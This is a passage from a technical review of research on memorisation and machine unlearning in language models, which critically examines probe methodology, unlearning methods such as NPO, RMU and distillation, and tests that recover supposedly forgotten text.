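They also found that larger models sometimes memorised data with few or no patterns later than smaller models did. Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite for random bits, so the effect of model size on patternless data may depend on how the models are trained.

### Separating weights by curvature

A model could use the same components to produce memorised and ordinary text but use the weights inside them differently. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate the two uses in OLMo 2 7B. They measured curvature, or how sharply the loss bends upward when the weights move in a given direction. Directions that many texts rely on have high curvature on average. If a direction matters for only one memorised text, its curvature may be high for that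 text but close to zero when averaged over many texts.

For each MLP weight matrix W, they collected the inputs to the matrix and the gradients at its output over about 20 million tokens. From these they computed two matrices, A for the inputs and G for the gradients. If vⱼ and uᵢ are the eigenvectors of A and G, and μⱼ and λᵢ the corresponding eigenvalues, then

W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

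Each term of the sum is a component of the weight matrix, and λᵢμⱼ estimates its curvature. In three late layers, the researchers kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. The calculation needs no list of memorised texts, but the researchers used memorised texts to choose which layers to edit.

The edit reduced exact recitation of held-out training passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. For historical quotations, where the model only had to supply the last eight tokens, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.04 to 22.84. This is an increase in loss of 0.18 nats per token, which reduces the average probability of the correct token by about 17%. The effect on other abilities was uneven:

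| Task | Share of original accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recitation | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning exactly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy on factual questions fell most for rarer kinds of facts. It fell by 78% for company chief executives but hardly changed for countries' largest cities.

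Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with a method that uses a set of memorised passages to learn which individual weights to switch off. That method reduced recitation of similar passages to 6.0%, but the model still completed 60.0% of the quotations. This fits the finding that the important attention heads differ between kinds of text. Merullo and colleagues do not claim that their edit fully removes memorised text, and they expect that further training could bring some of it back.

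### What each picture predicts about removal

If a text depended on a few dedicated weights, changing them should stop the model from producing it, whatever the prompt, without affecting other output. The experiment with 0.1% of the weights partly supports this, because such a small edit suppressed recitation, but the edit also disturbed other passages. When Huang and colleagues tested this kind of edit on the same model, altered prompts recovered more of the supposedly unlearned text than the original prompts did.

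Shared machinery predicts this result, because an edit can stop one prompt from producing the text while other prompts still produce it, and a stronger edit does more harm to general ability. On present evidence, this is the better explanation of why single texts are hard to remove. The sharing is uneven, however. Merullo and colleagues could suppress most recitation with moderate harm to general ability because memorised text relies heavily on weight directions that ordinary prose uses little. Arithmetic and rare facts also depend on those directions, and the edit suppresses memorised texts in bulk, so it does not show that a developer could remove the MIT licence and keep the Apache licence.

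If larger models have a compact trigger for reciting a memorised text, developers could stop the recitation more easily by disabling that trigger. The stored information would remain in the model, and another prompt might still retrieve it.

The control model predicted a quarter of the recited tokens without having seen the passages, so a model that has completely unlearned them should still get some tokens right. If its accuracy on a passage falls well below that of a reference model that was never trained on it, the edit has probably damaged the model's general ability to predict text, which relies on some of the same machinery as recitation.

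## How a probe is made to detect memorisation and not just words

A probe can perfectly separate a memorised text from a control without detecting memorisation, because the two texts contain different words. The words affect the hidden states, and the probe needs only one consistent difference. Rupa and Andy trained a toy transformer with 810,496 parameters to recite the sentence "The launch code for Project Orion is 88492". A probe then distinguished this sentence from a copy ending in 12345 with an accuracy of 1.000. The different numbers are enough for a classifier to separate the sentences, but in the version of their preprint dated 8 May 2026, Rupa and Andy present the result as evidence that the probe does not rely on superficial differences, because the sentences are the same up to the number.

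The same version reports elsewhere that such a probe reaches 1.000 for most pairs of strings, including pairs where the model has memorised neither. The researchers made several examples of each text by putting different short openings in front of it, which changes its hidden states only slightly. The examples of each text therefore form a tight cluster, and a linear classifier can separate almost any two tight clusters.

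When there are fewer examples than coordinates, a linear classifier can nearly always fit any assignment of labels, including a random one. One experiment on GPT-2 Medium used 84 hidden states with 1,024 coordinates each. Perfect accuracy on the probe's training examples is therefore not evidence that it detects memorisation.

### Control tasks

Researchers who probe language models for grammar have the same problem. A probe for parts of speech can score well by learning that "walk" is a verb, and "table" a noun, without using anything the model has encoded about grammar. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes this shortcut and uses a remedy that Hewitt and Liang proposed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The researcher assigns every word in the vocabulary a random tag, relabels the data so that each word has the same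 tag wherever it occurs, and trains the same type of probe on these labels. Since the tags are arbitrary, Hewitt and Liang argue, only the probe itself can learn them. They then compute

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research on the inner workings of AI models, a probe with low selectivity may have used spurious features. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

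Selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74.48% on its control task, only 19.80 percentage points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states cannot encode random labels, since they encode the identity of each word, and in a control task the word determines the label.

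*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike real language. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, so a classifier can do no better than memorise one tag for each word it saw in training and guess the most frequent tag for the rest.

A control only guards against the shortcut it was designed for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the true labels than on the shuffled ones, so they had detected more than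 position.

The main shortcut for a memorisation probe is to identify the text and output the label learned for it. A probe could learn random labels for eight licences this way as easily as true ones. Testing the probe on a text it was not trained on removes this shortcut, because it has learned no label for that text.

### The leave-one-out test

Rupa and Andy start with texts to which the model assigns a high probability. For Pythia-70M, they required a mean log-probability above −2 nats per token, which is a (geometric) mean probability of about 14%. For Mistral-7B, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, they required −1 nat, or about 37%. They gave each memorised text a control with altered wording, such as the version of the MIT licence that denies permission. The leave-one-out test then has three steps:

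1. Put 24 neutral openings, such as "Here is a passage:", in front of each text and each control, and record the last token's hidden state at every depth.
2. Set aside one memorised text and its control, and train a logistic regression on the remaining pairs at each depth. This is a linear probe that converts its weighted sum into the probability that a text is memorised.
3. Test the probe on the pair set aside, repeat until each pair has had its turn, and average the results.

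They compare the probe's accuracy with two baselines. For the shuffled-label baseline, they randomly reorder the labels in the probe's training data. Accuracy should then be about 0.5, and in Mistral-7B it was 0.497. This baseline can reveal errors in the procedure, such as test examples included in the training data by mistake, but not a shortcut that depends on the true labels.

The control-against-control baseline uses a second set of controls. The probe has to separate the first set from the second, again with one pair left out at a time. The model has memorised neither set, so any success must come from other differences. Subtracting this baseline gives the memorisation-specific gap at each depth d:

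gap(d) = accuracy(memorised texts vs controls, d) − accuracy(controls vs second controls, d)

At depth 6 of Pythia-70M, the accuracy is 0.992, which is 0.537 above the baseline of 0.455. The eight texts and eight controls have 24 openings each, for a total of 384, so this accuracy corresponds to 381 correct labels.

| Model | Memorised texts | Mean gap across layers | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
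| Pythia-70M | 8 | 0.347 | 0.537, at depth 6 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 7 | 0.191 | 0.449, at depth 21 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 0.297 | 0.471, at depth 11 |

Rupa and Andy also assembled a pool of 30 texts and verified that they were in the Pile, Pythia's training data. The largest gap for this pool was 0.413.

In all three models, then, a probe trained on some memorised texts can usually pick out others, but it may be detecting some feature the texts share other than memorisation.

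### Accuracy below one half

The baseline in the depth-6 example is slightly worse than guessing, so subtracting it gives a gap of 0.537, although the probe beat chance by only 0.492. This difference can be much larger. In the version of 8 May, another set of runs with seven licences gives mean gaps of 0.583 for Pythia-70M and 0.699 for Mistral-7B, well above those in the table. Since accuracy cannot exceed 1, the baseline for Mistral-7B averaged 0.301 or less, which means the probe was wrong about the two sets of unmemorised controls at least 69.9% of the time on average.

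A probe that is wrong 70% of the time has still detected something, because reversing its labels would make it right 70% of the time. Orientation-corrected accuracy takes this into account:

corrected accuracy = max(accuracy, 1 − accuracy)

At depth 6 of Pythia-70M, the corrected baseline is 0.545 and the gap falls to 0.447. In the Mistral-7B runs with seven licences, the corrected baseline is at least 0.699, so the mean gap can be at most 0.301 instead of 0.699. The correction matters more after unlearning, because an edit can reverse the signal a probe detects without removing it.

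Reversed results can arise by chance when there are few texts. The probe learns a rule from the other pairs, and that rule may happen to be wrong for the pair left out. All 24 versions of a text are nearly the same, so the probe tends to get them all right or all wrong.

Correcting for orientation also raises the score a probe can reach by chance. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the probe gets each of eight pairs entirely right or entirely wrong. Its accuracy will average 0.5, but its corrected accuracy will average about 0.64, because the correction turns any accuracy below 0.5 into one equally far above it. Reporting only the best of several depths raises the chance level further.

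A permutation baseline shows what scores chance can produce. The researcher shuffles the labels many times, each time repeating the entire analysis, including the correction and the choice of the best depth, and checks how often the score is at least as high as with the true labels. The shuffling should swap labels between whole texts and their controls, because shuffling the 24 versions of each text separately would treat them as independent evidence, which they are not.

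The number of texts limits how strong this evidence can be. With n pairs, there are 2ⁿ ways to decide which member of each pair to call memorised. Reversing every label at once leaves the accuracy unchanged, because the probe's answers and the correct answers both reverse. That leaves 2ⁿ⁻¹ distinct analyses:

- With eight pairs there are 128, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.8%.
- With the five pairs used for Mistral-7B there are only 16. Even if the true labels give the highest score of all, the p-value is 1/16, or about 6%, which misses the usual 5% threshold.
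- With 30 pairs there are more than 500 million.

### The choice of texts

Rupa and Andy report that their gaps hardly change across five random seeds for the probe. They acknowledge that logistic regression converges to practically the same solution from any starting point, so the gaps could hardly have varied, and their stability is reassuring only about the software.

They also resampled the 24 openings for GPT-2 Medium and obtained a 95% confidence interval of 0.184 to 0.203 for the mean gap. That interval covers variation between openings but not between texts. Leaving the BSD licence out of the pool reduced the mean gap from 0.191 to 0.095, a change about five times the width of the interval. The gap stayed positive whichever text they dropped, so no single text accounts for all of it, but its size depends heavily on which seven texts they chose.

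The pool of 30 texts is better evidence than the smaller pools, and the model certainly saw all 30 during training. The way the researchers selected the other texts leaves doubt about whether the model had seen them, because a model can assign a mean probability of 14% per token to boilerplate it has never seen.

But 28 of the 30 come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and where the same licences and notices appear in many files. The larger pool is therefore weak evidence about novels, news or private correspondence. Licences also borrow phrases from one another, so a text that the researchers leave out may closely resemble one the probe was trained on. If it does, the test again partly measures recognition of familiar wording.

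The preprint's 8 May version describes the signature in GPT-2 Medium as limited to certain kinds of text, with accuracies of 0.98 for licences but 0.50 for code and for placeholder Latin. A later version gives 1.000 for both code and placeholder Latin, so the earlier claim that the signature is weak or absent in them no longer stands. Neither version's results support a general claim about code or placeholder Latin, because the seven-text pool contained only one example of each.

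Accuracy can jump like this without a large change in the hidden states. Suppose the probe scores all versions of a memorised text higher than all versions of its control, but both sets of scores fall on the same side of the threshold. The probe then gives everything the same label, and its accuracy is exactly 0.5. A small shift in the threshold can separate the two sets and raise accuracy to 1.000. Different controls or training texts could cause such a shift, though it is unclear whether this happened here.

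AUROC, which the study of reasoning states uses, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. In this hypothetical case, AUROC would be 1.000 before and after the shift.

### Vocabulary, legal style and predictability

Leaving out a text prevents the probe from recognising that text, but the remaining memorised texts may still share words that their controls lack. Rupa and Andy tested this in Pythia-70M with 12 memorised prefixes, each paired with five alternatives that used the same vocabulary. Matching the vocabulary reduced accuracy at depth 0 from 0.79 to 0.36. It was 0.59 at depth 1 and 0.64 to 0.73 at depths 2 to 6.

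They conclude that the signal at the later depths comes from memorisation. The signal is fairly consistent, since at most one of the 12 sets scored below 0.5 at any of these depths, but it is much weaker than in the main test, where the score was 0.992.

The result at depth 0 also calls for caution. The hidden state there is just the embedding of the last token, which is the same whether or not the model has memorised the text before it. Correcting for orientation still raises the accuracy from 0.36 to at least 0.64, as high as the lowest uncorrected accuracy at depths 2 to 6. With so few texts, a probe can appear to detect memorisation even in a hidden state that memorisation cannot affect.

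Legal style could also explain the main result. To test this, the researchers wrote 19 legal passages with invented names, dates and addresses, and applied a probe trained on memorised texts and controls in GPT-2 Medium. The probe labelled 93.9% of the new passages as memorised at the embedding layer, 14.9% at depth 21, where the gap is largest, and 7.0% at the final depth. This is good evidence that the probe detects more than legal style in the later layers, although it comes from a single run.

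A probe that detected only how predictable a text is to the model could have separated the memorised texts from the invented passages just as well. All 19 invented passages had a mean log-probability below −2 nats per token (a geometric mean probability of less than 14%), while the memorised texts ranged from −0.54 to −0.002 (58% to almost 100%).

The main test has the same weakness. The researchers selected the memorised texts because the model predicted them well, then changed the wording to make the controls. The control-against-control baseline cannot correct for this, because both of its sets contain text that the model has not memorised and probably predicts less well.

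The model calculates its next-token probabilities from the last hidden state, so this state must contain information about the model's confidence. Predictability is therefore a particularly plausible explanation for the peak at the last depth of Pythia-70M. It is a less obvious explanation for the peak at depth 11 of Mistral-7B, although middle layers may also encode how familiar a text is.

Text can be predictable without being memorised, so researchers could also test a trained probe on predictable text that the model has never seen. If the probe labelled a new counting sequence as memorised, it would be detecting predictability. None of the controls described here includes such text.

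Tests for membership in the training data have similar problems. In the Wikipedia experiment by Cooper and colleagues, for example, a classifier might have distinguished the 2024 controls from the older passages by the names of new people and events, without using a language model.

A simple check is to train a classifier on the words alone and test it on the same held-out texts as the probe. If it does as well as the probe, the hidden states have added nothing. If the probe does better, the model's processing has contributed something, which may be memorisation or general knowledge of language.

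### Information from the prompt and from the weights

A model computes its hidden states from the prompt and its weights. When a tester runs the MIT licence through a model, the hidden states contain information about the licence's words even if the model was never trained on it. If training on the licence has changed the weights, the hidden states may also differ from those of a model that wasn't trained on it, and only this difference is evidence of memorisation.

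Probing only one model cannot distinguish memorisation from the words of the text. For a given model, whether a text is memorised depends only on which text it is, so a sufficiently flexible classifier with enough examples could learn the answer from the words. Nguyen and colleagues' classifier identified new sequences, which the model had not memorised, so it must have relied on information in the prompt.

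Rupa and Andy applied their test to a network with the same architecture as Pythia-70M but random weights. This network has memorised nothing, yet its mean gap was 0.188. That is more than half the trained model's mean gap of 0.347 and about the same as GPT-2 Medium's 0.191. Rupa and Andy suggest that token identity passes through the random layers. The 8 May version describes the trained model's gap as about 16 times the untrained model's, but the means above give a ratio of less than two.

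The trained and untrained networks differ much more at the last depth, where the gap was 0.537 in the trained model and −0.042 in the untrained network. The mean gap is therefore a poor measure of memorisation, and the result at depth 6 is the stronger evidence. GPT-2 Medium and Mistral-7B have no untrained comparison, so it is unknown how much of their gaps would remain with random weights.

Even at depth 6, the comparison shows only that training matters, not that training on the particular texts matters. An untrained network has not learned English, while a model trained on everything except the licences would have learned how legal notices are usually worded. It might assign a higher probability to "Permission is hereby granted" than to "Permission is explicitly denied", and a probe could detect that difference.

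A never-trained reference deals with this problem because it shares the model's architecture and the rest of its training data. The tester trains a new probe on each model, using the same texts and controls. If both probes score 0.9, there is no evidence of memorisation. If the probe on the reference scores 0.6, training on the texts has probably made them easier to detect. (The difference of 0.3 is not an amount of information, since accuracy has an upper limit and depends on the type of probe.)

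Rupa and Andy made this kind of comparison with their toy model, which had memorised fixed continuations for nine prefixes, with nine other prefixes for comparison. The reference was a second network with the same architecture. They trained it on all 18 prefixes but sampled new continuations in every pass, so it had no fixed string to memorise.

| Depth | Accuracy, memorising model | Accuracy, reference | Difference |
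|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.656 | 0.661 | −0.005 |
| 1 | 0.739 | 0.656 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.883 | 0.633 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.589 | 0.411 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.533 | 0.467 |

At depth 0, the probes do equally well on both models, so their success there must come from the words. As depth increases, accuracy rises in the memorising model and falls in the reference model. This is the preprint's clearest evidence that a leave-one-out probe can detect memorisation, but it also shows that a probe can reach an accuracy of 0.66 without detecting memorisation.

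The toy model differs greatly from a pretrained one because its texts were planted and it had little else to learn. A similar test of Pythia-70M would require removing the licences and their near-duplicates from the Pile and retraining the model. This would be manageable for a model that small but much more expensive for Mistral-7B.

Probes for recoverable content also need a reference model that was never trained on the article. The question about Paul O'Grady's stag party does not contain the answer, 2005, so the decoder cannot read it from the prompt. But the reference model could have learned from other sources that Elton John and David Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005, which would imply the year of the party. If a decoder also recovered 2005 from the reference model, its success on the unlearned model would not show that anything from the article remained.

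### Limits of any probe

A well-controlled probe can show that a model's hidden states contain certain information, but not that the model uses it. In Pythia-70M, removing the direction the probe relied on hardly affected recitation.

A probe that detects no memorisation is also only weak evidence that there is none. A linear probe can miss information that a more flexible classifier would detect, and a probe at one depth can miss information present at another. The result also depends on the examples used to train the probe. Rupa and Andy trained a probe on naturally memorised texts, and it performed at about chance on a sentence they had planted in Pythia-70M by fine-tuning, although the model had memorised that sentence.

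## What unlearning methods remove and what they leave

Most unlearning methods continue training a model with a new objective, which usually has two parts. One part changes the model's behaviour on the forget set, and the other tries to preserve its behaviour on other data, called the retain set. The methods differ mainly in the first part.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to raise the loss on the forget set, which makes the original wording or answer less probable. The loss has no upper limit, so too much gradient ascent can ruin the model's output on everything else. Gradient difference, or GradDiff, combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set to limit this damage.

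Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows down as it succeeds. If r is the current probability of a forget-set text divided by its probability before unlearning, NPO minimises the average of

(2/β) × log(1 + rᵝ)

where β is a positive constant. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ). This factor is 1 at the start and approaches zero as the text becomes less probable. With β = 0.1, it is about 0.013 once every token of a 50-token text has lost one nat. SimNPO is a simpler version that uses the average log-probability per token and does not compare the model with its earlier self.

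Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes hidden states at a chosen layer. It minimises

‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

where h is the current hidden state and h₀ the one before unlearning. The first term moves the hidden states of forget-set text towards a random direction u, scaled by c. The second keeps the hidden states of other text where they were, and α sets the balance between the two.

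Refusal tuning, often called IDK, trains the model to answer questions about the forget set with "I don't know" or something similar. MEMIT, a weight-editing method, calculates changes to the MLP weights of several layers so that a given prompt leads to a different continuation.

All of these methods except RMU target the model's output. They change hidden states only as far as the new output requires, so a probe may still detect traces of memorisation after the model stops reciting the text.

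### Two comparisons that settle little

Rupa and Andy compared several unlearning methods on texts that Pythia-70M had memorised during its original training. After unlearning, the probe's highest accuracy at any depth ranged from 0.857 to 0.929. On its own, this result looks like good evidence that the signature of memorisation survived.

However, the reported 95th percentile for this figure by chance is 0.929, so at least one chance result in twenty is as high as the best of these readings. This is partly because taking the highest of several depths favours lucky results. The two ends of the range equal 12/14 and 13/14, so with seven texts and seven controls they would differ by a single prediction. The comparison does not show whether the signature survived unlearning, because chance could produce readings this high and a test this noisy could easily miss a real signature.

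An earlier version of the preprint compares five methods on the toy transformer. NPO, SimNPO, RMU and refusal tuning all reduced the probability of a memorised sentence to below 1 in 10,000, while gradient ascent left it at 1.000. The probe scored 1.000 after every method, but it only had to separate one sentence from other text. A linear classifier can nearly always do that, so the probe would probably have scored 1.000 whatever the methods had removed.

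The perplexities in this comparison also cannot show how much each method damaged the network. The preprint reports a perplexity of 498.1 before unlearning, 4.8 after NPO and 403.3 after RMU, but elsewhere it gives about 1.4 for the original network on held-out text.

The same problem affects a test on GPT-2 Medium. Rupa and Andy changed 57 attention heads until the mean log-probability of the Apache licence's opening fell from −0.116 to −11.74 nats per token, which is a fall in geometric mean probability from 89% to less than one in 100,000. A probe could still separate the opening from an altered copy with an accuracy of 1.000. The fall in probability confirms that the edit suppressed the text, but the probe result is weak evidence about what remained.

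### A model trained to imitate one that never memorised

The strongest evidence that a signature can survive unlearning comes from distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce the predictions of another (the teacher). If the teacher never memorised the forget set, a student that imitates it should stop reciting that text.

Rupa and Andy trained their toy model, which had memorised nine continuations, as a student, with its never-trained reference as the teacher. The training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's. The data used for this training did not contain the memorised continuations.

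Distillation reduced the student's reported probability for the memorised text from 0.98 to 0.000026, close to the teacher's 0.0000072. In an earlier version of the preprint, which gives almost the same probability after distillation, perplexity rose only from 1.40 to 1.41. (The preprint labels these probabilities as minimums. If it means the minimum over the nine texts, some of the others may still be more probable.)

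The table shows the leave-one-out results for the memorising model and the teacher, and adds the results after distillation and after MEMIT on the same nine texts.

| Depth | Memorising model | After MEMIT | After distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.661 |
| 1 | 0.739 | 0.739 | 0.733 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.883 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.633 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.922 | 0.589 |
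| 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.533 |

At depth 3, the probe reached 0.922 on the student and only 0.589 on the teacher. Both networks processed the same prefixes and made similar predictions, so neither the input nor the output easily explains the difference. The student must have kept something from its earlier training.

MEMIT had even less effect on the probe. It reduced the probability of the memorised text to 0.000084, but the probe's accuracy at every depth stayed within 0.016 of the original. It also raised perplexity from 1.403 to 1.901, so it harmed the model's other output more than distillation did.

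Distillation probably leaves the signature in place because its objective compares only the student's predictions with the teacher's. The student starts with weights that already distinguish the nine memorised prefixes. Later layers can learn to ignore that distinction, and the objective then no longer penalises it. A new network trained on the teacher's predictions would not start with such weights, so the result applies only to distillation into the old model.

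This comparison is much better than the one on Pythia-70M because it includes a model that never memorised the texts. However, it covers only nine planted texts in a tiny network, and it concerns a signature rather than recoverable content.

### Generative probes

A generative probe can test directly for recoverable content because it has to produce the answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why an answer might be in a model's hidden states but not in its output.

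Suppose that moving the last hidden state R in some direction v adds the same amount to the score of every vocabulary item. The softmax function ignores such a change, so the output is the same wherever R lies along v. Information stored in that direction cannot affect what the model writes. If the score changes are not exactly equal, let ε measure how unequal they are. The researchers then derive two bounds:

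information in the output ≤ ε² × Var(μ)

information in the hidden state ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

Here μ is the average position along v for a given answer, N(μ) measures how widely these averages are spread, and τ² is the variance of the noise around them. Only the first bound depends on the output weights, through ε. If ε is zero, the output contains no information about the answer, however much the hidden state contains.

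The argument shows that this separation is possible, but not that any unlearning method produces it. The two bounds also differ slightly, because the first counts only what the output adds to the prompt, while the second may include information that the prompt supplies. We therefore need experiments to find out whether real models still contain the answers.

The researchers trained a separate decoder for each layer on 80% of the forget set. Each decoder received the hidden states for a question and the earlier tokens of its answer, and learned to predict the answer's next token. The loss covered only the answers.

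The TOFU experiment used a LLaMA model with about 1 billion parameters and 400 questions about 20 invented authors. A second language model judged whether each response implied the correct answer. After unlearning with NPO, SimNPO or RMU, decoders at intermediate layers generally recovered more answers than the model gave in its output.

However, the three unlearned models still answered 15.6% to 18.6% of the forget-set questions correctly, compared with 26.7% for the original model. The result shows that the hidden states contained more than the outputs revealed, but not that the answers would remain there if a model had stopped giving them entirely.

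The MUSE-News benchmark tests whether a model can continue news articles and answer questions about them. On a scale where exact continuation scores 100, LLaMA2-7B scored 56.3 before unlearning. It scored 0.3 after unlearning with NPO, and 0.0 after either SURE or SAM, two methods intended to be more robust. Decoders at several layers still recovered a significant amount of the articles' wording from all of these models.

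For the questions, decoders in the final layers also scored higher than the output, but the unlearned models had kept 61% to 84% of the original score. Each MUSE task had 100 items, which leaves about 20 for testing. One item can therefore change the average by up to five points, so small differences between layers or methods mean little.

### RMU and the two kinds of probe

The third benchmark, WMDP-Bio, uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. RMU reduced the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. Guessing among four options would give 25%. RMU also performed well at all layers against the linear probes from the original WMDP work.

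Reisizadeh and colleagues rewrote the questions to require answers in the model's own words, and used another language model to grade them. On this test, decoders recovered substantially more from the RMU model than from the models that had scored worse on multiple choice. The decoders also recovered a good deal from models unlearned with GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO, whose own output scored almost zero.

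A linear probe for multiple-choice questions and a generative probe can disagree because they have different tasks. The linear probe picks an option from a short list, using the hidden state at one position, so an unlearning method can defeat it by disturbing how it ranks the options. The generative probe receives a hidden state for every token of its answer, and it can get partial credit for an answer that contains only some of the relevant facts.

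A generative probe is also far more flexible. For LLaMA2-7B, its decoder has about 131 million weights (32,000 vocabulary tokens times 4,096 hidden-state coordinates). This flexibility helps the probe find information, but it also helps it learn what a plausible answer looks like. On WMDP-Bio, a fluent answer based on general biology might receive some credit even if the model no longer had the hazardous knowledge.

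A model never trained on the forget set would show how much of the score comes from such guesses, but Reisizadeh and colleagues do not list one among the models they probed. They compare the unlearned models with the original, which had seen the forget set. The missing comparison would be easy for TOFU because its forget set describes fictional authors, so any copy of the model not fine-tuned on them would serve. For WMDP-Bio, it would require removing the hazardous material from the pretraining data and retraining the model.

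How the decoder's data is split into training and test sets also matters. TOFU's forget set has 20 questions about each author. If the researchers split the data by question, the decoder could learn about an author's family or birthplace from the training questions and use it on the test questions. Keeping all the questions about an author in the same set would prevent this.

RMU's different results on the two probes are therefore good evidence that a linear probe's failure does not prove that the knowledge was removed, but weaker evidence about how much hazardous knowledge RMU left in the model.

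### Recovery without a probe

Several tests avoid these questions about decoders by making the unlearned model itself produce the text. The simplest test changes the prompt. Huang and colleagues used three methods to unlearn passages that GPT-Neo 125M had memorised, then tested about 1,000 altered prompts for each passage. Some prompts began or ended at a different point in the passage, and others replaced a word with a similar one.

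After unlearning by gradient ascent or by fine-tuning a small share of the weights, models given the original prompts produced all 50 tokens of the continuation for 22% of passages. The best of the altered prompts raised this to 56%. Switching off selected neurons worked better, but the longest match still grew from about 4 tokens to 14 when the prompt began or ended at a different point in the passage, and the model often produced repetitive text. A 50-token match is very unlikely to occur by chance, so these results show that the wording was still in the model.

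Repeated sampling can also reveal answers that a single response does not. Reisizadeh and colleagues measured how much of the material the models were meant to forget appeared within 64 sampled answers. On MUSE-News, the original model scored 96.4, and models unlearned with established methods scored between 83.3 and 93.2. But in 64 attempts, a model may guess a name or a year correctly. On TOFU, the model unlearned with RMU scored 96.7, higher than the original model's 84.3, which suggests that a high score does not always come from retained knowledge.

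Relearning tests go further and change the weights. The tester briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model and checks whether forgotten material returns. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, found that even harmless-looking training data could bring it back. Reisizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned their MUSE-News models for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set, with these results for continuing articles:

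| Method | Score after unlearning | Score after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 22.5 | 73.2 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| SURE | 0.0 | 39.5 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 |

The original model scored 56.3 before unlearning. GradDiff and SimNPO finished well above that, so they must have learned some of the wording during fine-tuning, perhaps because the evaluation included articles from the fine-tuning data. The other three models may also have learned part of what they appeared to recover. Fine-tuning a reference model never trained on the text for the same 75 steps would show how much, but the comparison does not include such a model.

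*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) fine-tunes a model on some of the facts it was meant to forget, then asks about others that do not follow from them. If the model can answer, the information must have come from its weights, since the fine-tuning data did not contain it. The generative probes also test on answers absent from the decoder's training data, but they train only the decoder.

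Quantisation can show that knowledge remains after unlearning, without any further training. It stores each weight with fewer digits, usually to save memory. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, rounding to the nearest tenth turns both values into 0.5, and the change is lost. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that quantisation alone can reverse unlearning. Rounding adds no information about the forget set, so any knowledge that returns must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

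### Recovery compared with retrained models

Xu and colleagues (2025) compared models' hidden states before and after unlearning and used the differences to distinguish reversible from irreversible forgetting. A small difference suggests that little has changed, but a large one does not mean that the model now resembles one that never saw the data.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, compared unlearned models with retrained ones. They worked with image classifiers, where training from scratch takes little compute, and treated one class of images as the forget set. They used ten models trained without that class to measure how much hidden states vary between models that have never seen it.

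The researchers measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same images and gives 1 for identical arrangements. They then fine-tuned each model on five images from the forgotten class and counted the epochs (passes through the fine-tuning data) it needed to recognise at least 90% of test images from that class.

| Model | Similarity to retrained models on the forget set | Runs that recovered | Epochs to recovery |
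|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.800 | 7 of 10 | 44–48 |
| SSD | 0.603 | 3 of 3 | 25–35 |
| POUR-D | 0.630 | 2 of 3 | 15–16 |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 3 of 3 | 4–5 |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 0 of 3 | none |

Before fine-tuning, all four unlearned models had almost no accuracy on the forgotten class, and they differed from retrained models by more than the retrained models differed from each other. During fine-tuning, SSD and POUR-D recovered accuracy on that class sooner than any retrained model, while keeping 76% to 83% accuracy on the remaining classes. This is good evidence that they had retained information useful for recognising the forgotten class.

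SCRUB's recovery is less convincing because the model's accuracy on the other classes fell to zero. The model had probably begun to assign every image to the forgotten class.

Similarity to retrained models also did not predict how easily a model recovered. Amnesiac was the least similar in this table and never recovered within the test. POUR-D was slightly closer to retrained models than SSD but recovered faster. Each method had only three runs, and recognising a class of images is a different task from reciting a text, so these rankings may not hold for language models.

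### Whether a surviving trace is a practical risk

The main objection to the probe results is that nobody has shown that a memorisation signature can be used to recover the memorised text. Rupa and Andy themselves leave this question open.

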